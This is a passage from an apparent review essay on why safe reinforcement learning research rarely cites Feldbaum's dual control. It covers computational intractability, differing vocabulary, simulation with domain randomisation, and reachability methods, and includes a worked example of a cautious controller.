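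Schoellig and colleagues discuss dual control only briefly, partly because they concentrate on offline learning, in which an engineer collects data first and designs the controller afterwards. This order removes most of Feldbaum's conflict between learning and control, because the engineer can disturb the system freely during the experiment and the controller doesn't need to learn during operation. Their tutorial says more about how to choose informative data, which it calls active learning, and gives criteria such as the expected reduction in uncertainty or the volume of the region that contains the parameters.

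The paragraph itself describes the objective of dual control as often splitting into two parts,

J = J_p + J_i

where J_p measures performance and J_i rewards information. This is a reasonable summary of many practical methods, but Feldbaum's formulation has no separate term for information. There, information is valuable only because it lowers the expected cost later. A designer who starts from the split has to choose J_i and its weight, and may end up with the fixed exploration bonus that did poorly in Klenske and Hennig's experiments.

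The tutorial's example of safe exploration does not use dual control. A learner has to swing up and balance a pole on a moving cart, and it sometimes takes a random action. A safety filter changes any action that would take the cart outside its permitted range. With the filter, the learner stayed within this range and needed fewer trials to achieve high returns, but what it found out from those trials still depended largely on chance.

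In their outlook, Schoellig and colleagues want systems that keep learning during operation, actively explore what they understand poorly, and preserve their guarantees. This is close to Feldbaum's problem with safety added, though they do not use his term "dual control" there.

### What passes from survey to survey

*When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) and the tutorial all cite García and Fernández's survey, so its division of the field has remained in circulation for more than ten years. The 2025 survey also cites a 1994 paper on risk in reinforcement learning and later work on risk-sensitive learning under constraints. An author can therefore trace the history of safe reinforcement learning back for decades without citing work from outside the field.

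The review *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) cites two histories of adaptive control and a paper on count-based exploration bonuses. Dual control is part of the history of adaptive control, so readers may learn of it through those histories. A count of papers that cite Feldbaum directly would miss this route.

### Why so few methods use it

Control engineers most often explain the neglect of dual control by its computational difficulty. Dong and colleagues write that researchers have long regarded it as intractable even for systems of moderate size, and Mendez and colleagues say that exact solutions are feasible only for relatively small problems. Intractability explains why hardly anyone solves the exact problem, but not why an author would leave the idea out. Researchers in Bayesian reinforcement learning cite an equally intractable equation and then approximate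 it. Tse and Bar-Shalom also had a working approximation for dual control in the 1970s, though Klenske and Hennig warn that today's readers will find the original papers hard to follow.

Different vocabulary makes the connection harder to find. Someone who searches for "safe exploration" or "Bayes-adaptive" will not find papers that discuss probing, caution and hyperstates. On the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, Vanessa Kosoy has developed delegative reinforcement learning, in which an agent can act for itself or hand a decision to an adviser who knows how to avoid traps. She writes about delegation, traps and regret, but a dual control theorist would recognize the conflict between learning and avoiding harm. The older term has also become less precise. According to Klenske and Hennig, people now use "dual control" both for the optimal balance and for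 methods that only roughly approximate it, so a search for the term would find many papers that have little to do with the Bellman equation over beliefs.

Simulation removes much of the practical need for dual control. If a robot can fall a million times in a simulator, its designer has little reason to calculate whether one more fall is worthwhile. The problem returns when the robot is used in the real world, whose parameters differ from the simulator's. A common response is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's parameters during training so that the policy can work on many possible systems.

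In the scalar system, domain randomisation can reproduce caution exactly. Suppose each training episode lasts one step and the designer draws a new gain b for it from a distribution with mean m and variance v. The policy sees only the state x. Training then minimises the average cost over all the draws,

(a x + m u)² + (r + v) u² + q

which is the cautious controller's objective. With a, m and r equal to 1 and v = 10, the policy learns to apply −0.083 x, the same control as in the earlier comparison of three controllers. A designer can therefore obtain a cautious controller without having heard of caution. This policy has no memory, so it cannot use anything it finds out about b and has no reason to probe. A policy with a memory, trained on longer episodes, could learn to probe early, as VariBAD's policies can.

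Episodic training makes the timing and size of experiments less important. If a clumsy experiment adds 10 more to the loss than the best one would, and the learner uses the result over 100,000 episodes, the extra loss is 0.0001 per episode. Klenske and Hennig say that simple exploration can succeed in this setting.

Simulation and restarts are less convincing explanations in the case of safe exploration, which assumes that real trials can do lasting damage. But much of the research uses benchmarks like Safety Gym, where the robot begins every episode intact, so researchers can study accidents without dealing with irreversible ones.

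Safety researchers who knew Feldbaum's work may also have had a good reason not to cite it. Classical dual control minimises an expected loss and does not guarantee that a machine will stay within a limit. In 2015, a researcher who needed that guarantee would have found more help in reachability analysis, which calculates the states from which a system can stay safe, or in the robust methods that control engineers had developed separately.

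If intractability were the main obstacle, authors would cite dual control and then approximate it, as Klenske and Hennig do. If vocabulary were the main obstacle, they would arrive at the same results under other names, and domain randomisation shows how easily that can happen. A handful of papers cannot show which pattern is more common. That would require a systematic count, using search terms from both fields and checking how each paper uses the works it cites.
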